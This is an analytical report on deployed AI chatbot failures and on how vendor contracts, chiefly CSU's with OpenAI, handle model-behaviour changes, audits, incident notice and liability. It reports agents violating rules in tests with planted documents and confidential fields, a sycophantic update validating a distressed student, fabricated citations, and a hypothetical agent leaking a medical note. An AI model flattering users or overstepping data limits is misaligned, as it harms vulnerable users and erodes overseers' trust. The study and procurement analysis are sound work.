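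The differences between kinds of work are more useful to a buyer. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs on refunds and orders, but 12 in 36 runs involving confidential fields and planted documents. Claude Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern, with 12 violations in 18 runs on refunds and orders and 3 in 36 on the other tasks. These samples are small, but a successful pilot in the finance office is weak evidence of how the same agent will behave in the student records office.

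An agent can also have a low violation rate while doing poor work, because one that does very little has few opportunities to do harm. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations, at 23% of its answered runs, but it completed only 30 of 122 correctly.

### Why public incidents give no rate

A single well-documented incident shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because the number of public cases depends on usage, detection and disclosure as well as the chatbot's failure rate. Suppose people have *n* conversations with a chatbot, each with a probability *p* of a harmful failure. If someone recognizes a failure with probability *d*, and a recognized failure becomes public with probability *r*, the expected number of public cases is *n* × *p* × *d* × *r*.

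Ten public cases in a million conversations could mean that one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong and every failure becomes public, or that one in 100 goes wrong and only one failure in 1,000 becomes public. The incidents alone can't show which is true, so estimating prevalence requires samples of conversations.

Some kinds of failure are also much more likely to become public than others. Anyone could question New York's chatbot or Tessa, and the people who exposed them were testing them deliberately. An expert could look up Deloitte's references and find that they didn't exist. Air Canada's passenger had lost money and had somewhere to take his complaint. When a chatbot praises a student's flawed lab report in a private workspace, no outsider can check the response, and the student loses no money and probably has no complaint. None of the five cases is mainly about sycophancy, which reflects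 how incidents become public more than how often chatbots flatter people.

Publicity about one failure can lead people to find others. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a Deloitte report for a government in Canada also contained fabricated research. Two cases at one firm could mean that it was unusually careless, or that people started checking its footnotes after the first case was publicized.

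Collecting more incidents doesn't remove the bias. Bajaj examined 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and other public sources, and classified 53% as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a user complaint or a manual review. Because someone eventually discovered all 36, the sample leaves out failures that nobody has found. It also leaves out obvious failures that staff fixed within minutes and never mentioned in public. The true share of silent failures could be higher or lower than 53%.

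Records from inside an organization can avoid some of these problems, but only if the organization counts successes as well as failures, as WhatsApp's engineers did with their 632 changes. Unless a law or contract requires disclosure, the organization also decides what to publish, and it has a reason to keep an embarrassing failure rate private.

Incidents are better suited to designing tests. A city about to launch a chatbot can spend an afternoon asking it about tips, housing vouchers and cash. Sadon and colleagues built seven of their 41 tasks by recreating failures they had seen in earlier runs. This approach works on familiar failures but can miss new kinds. In offline tests, the fixed rules in Wu's observer caught all six examples of failures like those they were designed for, with no false alarms on four sound texts. They caught none of four new kinds of fabrication, including an invented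 conference acceptance.

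## What the California State University contract with OpenAI says

A vendor that finds a fault in its chatbot generally doesn't have to tell a customer unless a law or contract requires it. The contract between OpenAI and the trustees of California State University (CSU) is a good one to check for such a requirement, because it covers the largest university deployment and the signed text is public. Both sides signed it on January 17, 2025. Its 32 pages include a data processing addendum (DPA), which governs how OpenAI handles personal data, and an order form with quantities and prices.

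To test the contract's clauses, suppose OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model and its replies to distressed students become more validating. A student writes that she has stopped going to class because everyone there despises her. The old model would have expressed sympathy, questioned whether this was true and suggested talking to an adviser. The new one agrees that her classmates sound cruel and that staying home makes sense. The case involves no hack of OpenAI or data leak.

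The contract, on its most natural reading, does not require OpenAI to tell CSU about this change. A few clauses might let somebody investigate it, but they serve other purposes, and using them this way would take some legal argument.

Three months after the signing, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It's unclear whether the update reached CSU's workspaces, but OpenAI explained the episode in public posts that CSU could read like anyone else.

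### Which texts apply

The contract starts from an OpenAI template dated November 18, 2024 and adds clauses that CSU apparently uses for all sorts of contractors, including rules on pollution insurance and child support. The parts don't always fit together well. For example, two unrelated clauses are both numbered 5.3.

OpenAI's standard agreement for other business customers is dated May 1, 2025. According to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, it took effect on May 31 and replaced OpenAI's *Business Terms*. The standard agreement is newer than CSU's contract, so some clauses may look better in CSU's version because OpenAI later made its template stricter, not because CSU negotiated them.

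CSU's DPA follows OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) and adds a sentence protecting the state's sovereign immunity. OpenAI (2025) has since issued a new standard DPA, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

CSU renewed its subscription in May 2026, but neither it nor OpenAI seems to have published the text of the renewal. LAist and EdSource reported the renewal's price and length but nothing about audits, incident notices or liability. The 2025 order form refers to a future renewal "under this Agreement". If CSU renewed that way, the 2025 clauses probably still apply, along with the versions of OpenAI's policies in force at the renewal.

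The parties also gave themselves 60 days after signing to agree in good faith on any extra terms CSU needed. That period ended around March 18, 2025, more than five weeks before the GPT-4o update. Any extra terms would be in a separate document.

Some of OpenAI's own terms override the negotiated text. Section 2.1 cancels OpenAI's online terms of use and terms of service, but under section 18.2, OpenAI's service-specific terms, a separate online document, prevail over the agreement if the two conflict. The DPA also overrides the main agreement. The order form ranks last, whereas the standard agreement puts it first.

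This ranking could matter to the distressed student. In its service-specific terms, updated November 13, 2026, OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions. CSU's contract applies the version in force at the latest order form or renewal, so the November text probably won't bind CSU until CSU renews again or starts using a newly added service.

The table compares CSU's 2025 contract with OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025 and standard DPA of January 2026. The numbers refer to sections of CSU's contract.

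| Subject | CSU contract | OpenAI's standard terms | Effect in the imaginary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | OpenAI may have to show CSU its logs after a security incident (5.13) | "Reasonable assistance" after a data breach | None |
| Audit | Yearly security reports and risk assessments, a CSU audit if the law requires one, and access for state auditors (5.2, 5.6, 9.3) | Yearly security reports, and a yearly data audit if privacy law requires one | State auditors might be able to investigate |
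| Incident notice | Within 72 hours of learning of unauthorized use or disclosure of data (5.13) | "Without undue delay" after a data breach | None |
| Model changes | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality, with a right to leave and a refund (2.4) | The same notice, five business days to decide, no refund mentioned | Probably none |
| Liability | Capped at 12 months' fees, but not for breaches of confidentiality (15.2) | The same cap, without that exception | The cap applies unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted willfully |
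| Use of content | No training on it, and no use to improve services unless CSU agrees (2.3, 4.2) | No use to improve services unless the customer agrees | None, unless OpenAI trained the update on CSU's conversations |

### Two kinds of incident

The strongest notice requirement is in Section 5.13, which requires OpenAI to report a "Security Incident" to CSU in writing within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The contract defines a Security Incident as any use or disclosure of University Data that neither the contract nor CSU has authorized. University Data means personal information, data protected by CSU's security policy, and anything else CSU has designated as confidential.

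OpenAI's report must describe what happened and when, which data was involved, who used or received it, and what the company is doing to limit the harm and prevent a repeat. OpenAI must also cooperate with CSU's investigation. That cooperation "may include" letting CSU staff see log information, so this clause doesn't guarantee them access to the logs.

CSU's clause is still better than OpenAI's standard terms. Under the 2026 DPA, OpenAI has to give notice only of a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or exposure of personal data, and the DPA sets no fixed deadline for that notice. CSU's definition doesn't require a breach of security, so it would also cover an OpenAI employee with legitimate access who used students' chats for an unauthorized project.

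The student who is staying home has experienced a model-behavior incident but not a security incident. The reply was bad for her, but OpenAI used her message only to generate it, as the contract allows, and showed it only to her. The 72-hour clause therefore doesn't apply.

The two kinds of incident can overlap, especially when the product is an agent. Suppose an agent with access to a professor's files attaches a student's medical note while sending out a reading list. The model has misbehaved and also disclosed protected data, so CSU could reasonably argue that OpenAI must report it. OpenAI might argue in its defense that the professor gave the agent access. Still, the clause probably covers more misbehavior by agents than by chatbots, because agents handle more data that they could send to the wrong place.

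A 72-hour deadline also suits data incidents better than changes in a model's behavior. OpenAI can usually identify when it learned that somebody had copied a file. It would be harder to say when it learned that its model had become too validating, because the evidence might start with a few complaints, followed by a slightly worse test score and then a pattern across thousands of conversations. Simply adding "harmful replies" to the definition of a security incident would leave the parties arguing over when the 72 hours began.

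The contract does mention harm to people in its definition of a "Security Emergency", which includes use of the service that could reasonably result in a "credible risk of harm". But this term covers what users do with the chatbot, and it mainly gives OpenAI the right to ask CSU to suspend the user's account. If OpenAI applied it here, the student could lose access to the chatbot without CSU learning that the model had changed.

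### When OpenAI changes the model

Section 2.4 lets OpenAI update its services periodically. If an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", OpenAI must notify CSU by email, and CSU can end the contract with 30 days' notice and get back the fees for the unused period. Customers on the standard agreement have five business days to decide whether to end theirs. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes a version of that agreement dated January 1, 2026 with the same deadline.

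The contract doesn't define "functionality". CSU could argue that a chatbot has lost a function if it no longer encourages distressed students to get help. This argument would be stronger if the feature list attached to the order form promised such encouragement. OpenAI could reply that every feature still works, and would probably win, because "functionality" usually means what software can do, such as read a file, not how good its advice is. OpenAI would also be the first to judge whether a change was serious enough to report, and the clause sets no deadline for the email.

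Section 2.4 also protects CSU from getting a permanently worse service than other ChatGPT Education customers, but that doesn't help if every university gets the same update. It also isn't entirely clear which product is the benchmark, because CSU seems to have bought a reduced version. CSU paid $2.50 a month for each basic license in 2025–26, and the order form let it upgrade a user to the "standard ChatGPT Edu offering" for an extra $5.50 a month. Evidence from another university's ChatGPT Edu workspace may therefore not describe what most CSU students use.

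OpenAI must warn CSU at least 60 days before making its security measures materially weaker overall, and CSU then has five business days to cancel and get a refund. OpenAI doesn't promise standard customers any advance warning, and they have five business days after the change to cancel. The 60-day clause shows that OpenAI can commit to giving a large customer advance notice of a product change, but it has made no such commitment about the model's behavior.

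CSU has a different argument under the warranty in section 13.1, where OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. The contract defines documentation to include what OpenAI makes publicly available, so CSU could try to include OpenAI's system cards. If a card reported low sycophancy and an update made the model much more flattering, CSU might claim that the service no longer matched its documentation. OpenAI would answer that a test result describes a model's behavior on one set of prompts and is not a promise about later versions.

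CSU's contract also requires OpenAI to perform the services professionally and to the industry's prevailing standards, which the standard agreement does not. In January 2025, CSU would have struggled to show that the industry tested every update for sycophancy, since OpenAI itself didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic now both measure sycophancy, so a vendor that skipped such a test would find it harder to claim that it was following normal practice.

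If OpenAI broke either promise, CSU could give written notice of a material breach and end the contract if OpenAI didn't fix the breach within 30 days. But CSU would have to discover the breach first, because neither promise requires OpenAI to report one.

The federal version of OpenAI's agreement gives the buyer more protection. In the text that the General Services Administration approved on April 30, 2026, OpenAI agrees that no material reduction in services will take effect for the government without the government's consent. Federal agencies would have the same difficulty as CSU in proving that a change in tone is a reduction in services. If they proved it, they could refuse the update and keep the rest of the service, whereas CSU's remedy is to leave.

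Under the first contract, CSU could leave early only for specific reasons, such as an uncorrected breach or the loss of state funding. The 2026 renewal improved on this by letting CSU cancel annually with advance notice, according to LAist. CSU could therefore cancel over a change in the chatbot's replies without having to prove that the product had lost functionality, but only if it learned of the change before the notice deadline.

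### Who could inspect what happened

Section 5.2 entitles CSU to a copy of OpenAI's latest audit reports up to once a year. The audits cover the design and effectiveness of the company's security policies, procedures and controls. CSU must treat the reports as confidential. The standard agreement has the same clause.

Under section 5.6 of CSU's contract, OpenAI must also provide its latest SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, and answer CSU's follow-up questions. OpenAI must assess the risks of its own use of customer data every year, and CSU can ask for the latest results. None of this would reveal the student's problem. An auditor might check who can open stored conversations, but OpenAI could pass that check even if the chatbot gave terrible advice in those conversations.

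Section 5.6 also allows an audit by CSU, in broader wording. An independent third party may examine OpenAI's "operations" as well as its facilities, financial records and security systems, as far as they relate to the contract. Operations could well include the tests OpenAI ran before giving the new model to students. The visit must take place within 14 days of CSU's written notice, and OpenAI must make any necessary corrections at its own expense.

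However, CSU has this right only "to the extent required by applicable law". CSU would have to cite a law that requires an audit, not just one that allows it, and data protection laws are more likely to require an audit of data handling than of a chatbot's tone. If California required public universities to check their chatbots for harm to students, the clause could become much more useful without being changed.

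The DPA has a narrower audit clause, which covers only whether OpenAI is handling personal data as promised. Where the law permits, OpenAI can provide a summary of a third party's audit instead. Because the DPA overrides the main agreement, OpenAI might try to answer a request for a privacy audit under section 5.6 with such a summary.

State auditors have a better chance. Section 9.3 lets CSU's own auditor and the California State Auditor examine the agreement for three years after the final payment, on any matter connected with its performance. Unlike CSU's own audit right, this one doesn't depend on another law requiring it. If OpenAI promised to meet industry standards, whether it tested an update properly is arguably a matter of performance. OpenAI could object that the clause lets auditors examine the agreement, not the company's models, and the clause doesn't list any records OpenAI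 must hand over. Auditors also tend to work slowly, so they might explain the episode a year later but would be unlikely to catch it while students were still using the model.

The contract's broadest right of access is in a clause about discrimination. OpenAI may not deny anyone the contract's benefits because of, among other things, a mental disability. To check compliance, CSU or the Civil Rights Department can demand OpenAI's books, records and "all other sources of information" with as little as 24 hours' notice. CSU could argue that it needs to find out whether students with depression now get worse service than their classmates. That argument is a stretch, because the model is reacting to what a student writes and hasn't excluded her from anything. But the clause lets CSU look for evidence without proving discrimination first.

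If the student's family sued, section 5.10 would require OpenAI to preserve data and make its people available to CSU at no charge, including to testify. The same applies in administrative proceedings. This is probably the clearest duty to provide information about a harmful reply, but it starts only after the harm has led to a legal case. Disputes between CSU and OpenAI go to court in San Francisco, while standard customers must usually accept arbitration, which is mostly private.

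The contract does provide for regular scrutiny of one aspect of how well the product serves students, its accessibility to people with disabilities. Outside auditors must test this, and OpenAI must share the results. If the results show that using the service would put CSU in breach of its own accessibility duties, CSU can end the contract unless OpenAI fixes the problem within 90 days. CSU can also ask for further reviews and demonstrations at any time. These terms don't cover the quality of the product's advice, but they are a useful precedent because OpenAI accepted outside testing, disclosure, a deadline for repairs and a right to leave over something other than data security.

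### Who bears the cost

Section 4.3 makes CSU solely responsible for judging whether the chatbot's output is accurate and appropriate for its purposes. The standard agreement has the same wording, and OpenAI's older *Business Terms* added that customers should use human review where appropriate.

This rule is reasonable for a law firm that checks every contract a chatbot drafts, but it fits CSU badly. The university would have to judge replies to several hundred thousand people, on any subject, after telling them that it doesn't monitor individual conversations. It could test the chatbot with its own prompts or study the chats of students who volunteered. But a test in September wouldn't show the effects of an update in October, and OpenAI doesn't have to tell CSU when to test again.

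OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for "Customer Content", which the contract defines to include everything the chatbot writes, although the name suggests only material that the customer supplied. Apart from what it expressly promises elsewhere, OpenAI does not promise that this content will be accurate and accepts no liability for it.

The student's family might sue CSU. Many contracts include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's costs if a third party makes a claim. OpenAI's indemnity covers only claims that its services infringe intellectual property, such as a copyright. The service-specific terms add protection for the chatbot's output, also only for intellectual property. CSU would therefore have to pay for its own defense against a claim that the chatbot had hurt a student, then try to recover the money by showing that OpenAI had breached the contract.

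In return, CSU indemnifies OpenAI, as far as the law permits, against claims related to use that violates the agreement, applications that CSU builds, and what users type into the chatbot. In OpenAI's standard agreement, the last item is instead all Customer Content, which also includes the chatbot's replies. A university on the standard terms might therefore have to pay OpenAI's costs if someone sued the company over a harmful reply. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* covered only what users typed, so the company appears to have widened the clause after CSU signed.

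OpenAI could argue that a claim about a reply is also related to the message that prompted it, so CSU's narrower wording doesn't fully protect it. CSU would still be worse off if the renewal adopted the newer wording. The federal agreement removes the customer's indemnity completely.

Even if CSU proved a breach, section 15.2 would limit what it could recover to the fees it had paid in the 12 months before the event. CSU had two invoices under the first contract, for $1.92 million in January 2025 and $15 million that July. If it paid each within the 30 days allowed, the limit would have been about $1.9 million for an event at the end of March 2025, $16.9 million for one in October and $15 million for one at the end of March 2026. The most CSU could recover for the same update would therefore have been almost nine times as much in October as in March 2025, regardless of the harm to students.

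The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. Since students' conversations count as confidential information, it probably wouldn't apply to a leak of those conversations either. OpenAI would also have to reimburse CSU in full for investigating and dealing with a security incident, including a year of credit monitoring for the people affected if the exposed data could lead to identity theft. No clause requires OpenAI to provide comparable support, such as counseling, to students who received harmful replies.

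The contract also requires OpenAI to carry at least $10 million of insurance coverage for each data incident, but only $2 million for each event involving bodily injury or property damage. Whether a general liability policy would cover an injury caused by a chatbot's advice depends on the insurer's terms.

Federal agencies get better protection here as well. In their version, the cap doesn't apply to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. CSU would have to prove gross negligence, which is considerably harder.

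The student can't enforce CSU's contract, because section 18.10 rules out rights for anyone except the two parties. She could still sue OpenAI under other laws, and the cap on what CSU can recover probably wouldn't apply to her claim.

### What each side may do with the conversations

Section 2.3 prohibits OpenAI from using CSU's conversations to train AI models. Section 4.2 also prohibits using them to develop or improve OpenAI's services unless the customer explicitly agrees. The customer is the board of trustees, so it isn't clear that a student can agree on its behalf. These terms are hard to reconcile with a setting CalMatters found that lets CSU students choose to share their data for training.

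If OpenAI trained the updated model in the imaginary case on CSU students' conversations without permission, that would be an unauthorized use of University Data and therefore a security incident, which OpenAI would have to report within 72 hours. The report would concern the misuse of data, but CSU would at least learn about the new model and could ask what else had changed.

The contract is less clear about users' ratings, which probably contributed to the GPT-4o problem. OpenAI's standard agreement lets it use customers' feedback without restriction, but CSU's contract has no such permission. CSU may have had it removed, since the contract defines "Feedback" but doesn't use the word in any other clause, and a nearby clause contains only the words "Intentionally omitted". The contract could be read to treat a student's click on a thumbs-up button as feedback from CSU, as University Data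 or as neither.

The DPA makes a significant exception to the ban on improving services. OpenAI may use information derived from CSU's personal data to improve its systems, provided that the information no longer identifies anybody or CSU itself. This is in tension with section 4.2, and the DPA prevails if the two conflict. Privacy advocates might dislike the exception, but it also weakens any claim that the contract prevents OpenAI from learning, through anonymous statistics, how its chatbot treats CSU students. The standard 2026 DPA doesn't include this permission.

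CSU owns the chatbot's output, and the service-specific terms give its administrators access to logs. The contract prohibits using output to develop competing AI models, except for models that classify data. CSU could therefore use replies from its own workspace to build a classifier that flags undeserved praise or excessive validation. It couldn't give that classifier to the University of California, because the exception doesn't cover models that the customer distributes to third parties. Each university might have to train its own, though they could share written definitions of these behaviors.

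A classifier could show CSU that replies to distressed students had changed, but to learn why, CSU would need to know what OpenAI had altered and what OpenAI's tests had found. The DPA already lets OpenAI process CSU's data for "insights, reporting, analytics" and safety monitoring, so OpenAI could compare the replies before and after an update and give CSU the totals without new permission to use the data. No clause requires OpenAI to do either.

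## What other contracts include

The CSU contract is fairly typical. Neither Anthropic's nor Microsoft's standard terms clearly require the company to tell a customer that its model has started giving worse advice. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for US federal agencies don't either. Contracts differ more on data breaches, audits and liability, and CSU's contract isn't always the strongest on these.

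A buyer that doesn't negotiate usually gets a main agreement and a DPA, both written by the vendor. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on June 17, 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, and its *Data Processing Addendum* took effect on February 24, 2025. Microsoft's DPA is dated April 1, 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). A newer edition is dated November 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), but customers generally keep the edition that was in force when they last bought or renewed a subscription. Microsoft last revised its general terms for online services on November 15, 2026.

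| Subject | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Access to conversations | The organization can access and control its users' data | The customer can "access, extract and delete" its data throughout the subscription |
| After the contract ends | A copy on request, and deletion within 30 days | 90 days to extract the data, then deletion within another 90 |
| Audit by the customer | Covers security and privacy controls, normally once a year at most | Only if privacy law demands more than Microsoft's own reports provide |
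| Notifiable incident | Breach of Anthropic's security that affects personal data, within 48 hours | Breach of security that affects the customer's data, "without undue delay" |
| Model changes | No clause | "Commercially reasonable changes", with no duty to announce them |
| Bad replies | The customer evaluates replies and must warn users | High-risk uses are at the customer's own risk |

Microsoft treats a chatbot's replies as the customer's data, so the customer's right to extract its data covers replies as well as prompts. Under either vendor's terms, a university that ends its contract because the chatbot gave bad advice needs to export the evidence quickly. A month after the contract ends, Anthropic may already have deleted the data, unless it kept it for a legal reason, because of a dispute or to combat harmful use.

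The DPA doesn't cover Microsoft's Web IQ service or Bing searches made through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. If a chatbot built on Foundry gave bad advice because of something it found on the web, the customer might have no contractual right to the record of that search.

### Faster notice of fewer incidents

Anthropic's 48-hour deadline is shorter than CSU's 72 hours, but it covers fewer events because it applies only when Anthropic's own security has failed. If Claude sent a student's medical note to the wrong people while using a professor's files with her permission, Anthropic could reasonably decide that its clause didn't apply, but CSU's clause probably would apply.

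The DPA in OpenAI's federal terms has a 72-hour deadline, which also applies only to breaches of security. Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Partners)*, an October 2024 document for companies such as resellers, defines "Data Incident" in much the same way. The companion *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* covers Google Workspace, the office suite that includes Gemini.

One federal clause requires reports about conversations rather than data, but the customer reports to the vendor. It applies to agencies that build their own applications on a version of OpenAI's service approved under FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud products. These agencies must screen conversations for abuse, and if they notice a spike in severe cases, they must notify OpenAI and discuss it in good faith. OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the agencies about a spike in bad replies. The clause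 shows that a contract can require notice of a worrying pattern without setting an exact threshold or a fixed deadline.

### What a SOC 2 report examines

When a customer asks for an audit, the vendor usually offers a SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm writes it, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, and the vendor can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report assesses whether the vendor's controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

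Anthropic's DPA lists the kinds of controls such an audit examines, including encryption, background checks, passwords of at least 16 characters and prompt removal of access when an employee leaves. To test the last of these, an auditor might choose 25 of the employees who left during the year and compare each person's last day with the day the company closed their account. The report would list any late closures as exceptions.

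None of this requires anyone to read a chatbot's replies. Two parts of the audit are less relevant than they sound. One is change management, which at Anthropic includes procedures to test and approve changes to systems that process customer data. An auditor could confirm that somebody approved a model update before release. But OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update went through the company's usual checks, so it might well have passed such an audit.

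The other is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and as intended. For a payroll system, that means paying people the right amounts. A chatbot that receives a lab report, writes a reply and delivers it to the right student would probably satisfy an auditor, even if the reply gives undeserved praise.

A vendor could require a sycophancy test for every new model, and an auditor could check that the vendor had run it. This would be an improvement, but the auditor's report might still not show how well the model did.

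Customer-run audits have similar limits. Unlike CSU's contract, Anthropic's standard terms let the customer request an audit even if no law requires one. But the audit covers only Anthropic's controls and compliance with the DPA. The two sides must agree on the details in advance, and the customer normally pays Anthropic's costs as well as its own. Microsoft's regular audits cover the security of its computers, computing environment and data centers.

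### When the vendor changes the model

Anthropic's standard customers can leave at any time if they dislike a new model, but the terms don't entitle them to a refund or advance notice of the change. Microsoft's customers keep the same contract terms for the length of their subscription, but Microsoft can change the product during that time.

Microsoft is much more open about changes to its terms. Its *Summary of Changes* (2026) is a dated public log that customers can subscribe to. It records revisions to the terms on responsible use of AI in May, July, August and November 2026, and also notes when products are renamed. Microsoft could publish a similar log of changes in how Copilot behaves, though it would first have to measure them.

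Microsoft also notifies customers before it gives a new subcontractor access to their data. In May 2026, it cut the notice period for AI subcontractors from six months to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). Customers could learn from such a notice that another company's model would soon answer some of their questions, but they wouldn't get one if an existing supplier provided a worse model.

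The most useful promise about behavior is in the federal version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which includes product terms dated May 1, 2025. Anthropic warrants that it developed its services in line with the relevant model cards, and that the services are "intended to operate" in line with them. Model cards, like OpenAI's system cards, are published reports on a model and its safety tests. Anthropic's standard terms don't include this warranty.

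If a model card reported very little sycophancy and Claude then flattered everybody, a federal agency would have a better argument than CSU. CSU would first have to show that OpenAI's system cards count as product documentation. But the word "intended" weakens the promise, because Anthropic could fall short without breaking it. When Anthropic replaces a model, the new model's card presumably applies, so an agency couldn't use the clause to require the new model to behave like the old one.

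### Who answers for a bad reply

Anthropic, like OpenAI, makes the customer responsible for deciding whether a reply suits its purposes. Customers must also warn users to check factual claims before relying on them. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* apply the same rules to schools and generally limit damages to the past 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. For beta features, the product terms attached to the federal version set the limit at the past year's fees or $1,000, whichever is less. That limit gives buyers a reason to be cautious about features like the Outlook connector, which the University of Chicago has left switched off.

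If someone sues over a harmful reply, customers on Anthropic's standard contract are somewhat better off than those on OpenAI's. Anthropic's customers must defend it against claims about the data they supplied or about prohibited uses, but not against claims about Claude's replies in general. OpenAI's current standard agreement also requires customers to defend OpenAI against claims about replies.

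Microsoft's terms could be much harsher. They define a "High-Risk Use" as one in which a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. The customer must cover Microsoft's costs from any claim arising from such a use, even a claim that Microsoft was negligent, and no liability cap applies. Microsoft was probably thinking of uses such as industrial machinery, but if a student asked a campus chatbot about suicide and a bad answer contributed to her death, Microsoft could argue that this was a high-risk use. The university could reply that it had licensed an office assistant and never offered it as a crisis service. A university would be wise to settle the question before it signs.

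Federal agencies don't have to cover OpenAI's costs, but they must warrant that "Customer Content", which includes the chatbot's replies, won't lead to third-party claims against OpenAI. An agency can't know this about replies the model hasn't written yet. If a member of the public sued OpenAI over advice from an agency's chatbot, OpenAI could accuse the agency of breaking the warranty.

Universities often make users responsible for checking the chatbot's output. The University of California's *OpenAI* (2024), a page on its procurement site, describes a systemwide agreement for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu that took effect on June 13, 2024. The agreement requires UC to give users terms of use, based on a template that each campus can adapt. UC Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services* makes the user "solely responsible" for evaluating whether the output is accurate and appropriate. Drexel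 University, in its *Drexel ChatGPT Edu Terms of Use*, tells users to treat results like a draft and verify facts and citations.

OpenAI leaves it to the university to check the chatbot's answers, and the university leaves it to the user. This works well when a professor asks for a summary of her own paper. But a student who asks a question because she doesn't know the answer is the person least able to check it, and she won't catch flattery that she believes.

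### Publishing what a buyer finds

A university that measured sycophancy in its own workspace would probably want to publish the results. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms give the customer ownership of the chatbot's replies, which helps, although the university would still have to protect its students' privacy. Several other clauses could hinder publication.

Audit reports are usually confidential. Microsoft and the auditor can both restrict who sees Microsoft's reports. Anthropic's customers may use the results of an audit they paid for only to meet their regulatory audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic is complying with the DPA, so a university couldn't include them in a public comparison of vendors.

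OpenAI's federal terms prohibit both sides from making public statements about the agreement or their relationship without written permission. A paper on how a model answers test questions probably wouldn't break this rule, but an agency's report on what went wrong with its own ChatGPT deployment might. Agencies must also give OpenAI a chance to object before releasing its confidential information under the Freedom of Information Act. Anthropic's standard terms don't have a similar ban on public statements. Under those terms, Anthropic may name its customers publicly unless they opt out, and it asks them to consider providing a quote for publicity.

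OpenAI prohibits customers from bypassing its safety measures, and Microsoft prohibits them from deliberately evading the hidden instructions that restrict its chatbots. These rules could block a study of whether users can trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, but they should not block a sycophancy test, which needs only ordinary questions.

Automated tests are riskier. In May 2026, Microsoft added a rule to its terms for Office and Microsoft 365 applications that prohibits using output generated through bots to train or evaluate AI models. Microsoft called this a clarification, and the rule seems to be aimed mostly at people who want to copy its products. But a university that used a script to ask Copilot in Word 1,000 questions might break the rule, and should get Microsoft's written permission first. UC Davis users may extract data from OpenAI's services only through the API, so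 a student who wrote a program to copy her own chats from the website for a research project could be violating the terms.

None of these documents gives customers research access to a vendor's test results or monitoring data. Anthropic's product terms include an optional Development Partner Program, but in it customers share data with Anthropic, which may use it to train models.

Other clauses help buyers a little. UC Davis' terms, like CSU's contract, allow people to build classifiers from ChatGPT's output as long as the classifiers aren't distributed to outsiders. A vendor that makes customers responsible for evaluating its chatbot's replies would also find it hard to object when customers do this systematically.

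### What buyers negotiate, and what stays private

Buyers that negotiate seem to focus on data, access and price. UC's page lists confidentiality for prompts and replies, a data security appendix and a commitment to meet accessibility standards within 12 months. Most members of the project team worked in IT, security or procurement. A few came from UC's health systems, and none had a job title in counseling or student affairs. When UC Davis renewed its ChatGPT Edu contract, the changes it announced were a lower price, new usage limits and a weekly allowance of credits.

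The UC agreement lasts three years, with two optional one-year extensions, so the deal UC announced in November 2026 may be a purchase under that agreement.

Signed chatbot contracts from outside the United States seem harder to find. The English town of Alton has Microsoft's April 2025 DPA on its website, but this appears to be the standard text. *Standard amendmends to the Microsoft Customer Agreement*, a list from the German IT reseller Bechtle, includes changes for customers in Argentina and Switzerland and for people bound by professional secrecy. These changes also concern who may see data and where it may go.

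Public contracts are weak evidence of what private ones contain. Public universities have clauses that a company wouldn't need, such as access for state auditors, and they may have to disclose terms that a private buyer can keep secret. A large bank, for example, may have privately negotiated early warning of model changes. Even if researchers obtained six private contracts at random and found no such clause, as many as 39% of all private contracts could still have one, because at that rate six random contracts would all lack it about 5% of the time (0.61^6). The public documents are weaker evidence than such a sample, since they weren't chosen at random and several come from the same templates. They are more useful for showing what a buyer gets if it doesn't ask for anything else.

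The few signed agreements from other customers that are public look ordinary. StackAI, which sells tools for building AI agents, has posted a DPA with Anthropic (2023) that defines a security incident as a breach of security, although the definition explicitly includes unauthorized access by insiders. A signed agreement from March 2025 in a public registry of school data contracts uses the standard DPA from Microsoft (2025). But both documents are about data protection, and a promise about a model's behavior would more likely be in the main contract or a separate letter.

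## Whether buyers can demand logs, audits and incident reports

The published terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't clearly require the companies to tell a customer when a model starts behaving worse. A buyer can still ask for a contract term that does. Whether the vendor agrees depends on what it would lose by refusing and whether a law already requires it to disclose the same information.

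### How much leverage a university has

CSU pays OpenAI $13 million a year, but the deal is probably worth more to OpenAI as publicity and as a way to reach future customers. In spring 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, roughly a thousand times the number of licenses CSU bought for the following year. According to Mashable, OpenAI has said it hopes students will form relationships with personalized chatbots and keep them after graduation. A public departure by CSU would hurt both OpenAI's publicity and its access to these future customers.

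In October 2026, San Diego State students called on the CSU system to cancel its contract with OpenAI (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). Protests like this give administrators a reason to ask for better terms, and give OpenAI a reason to offer something administrators can show their critics.

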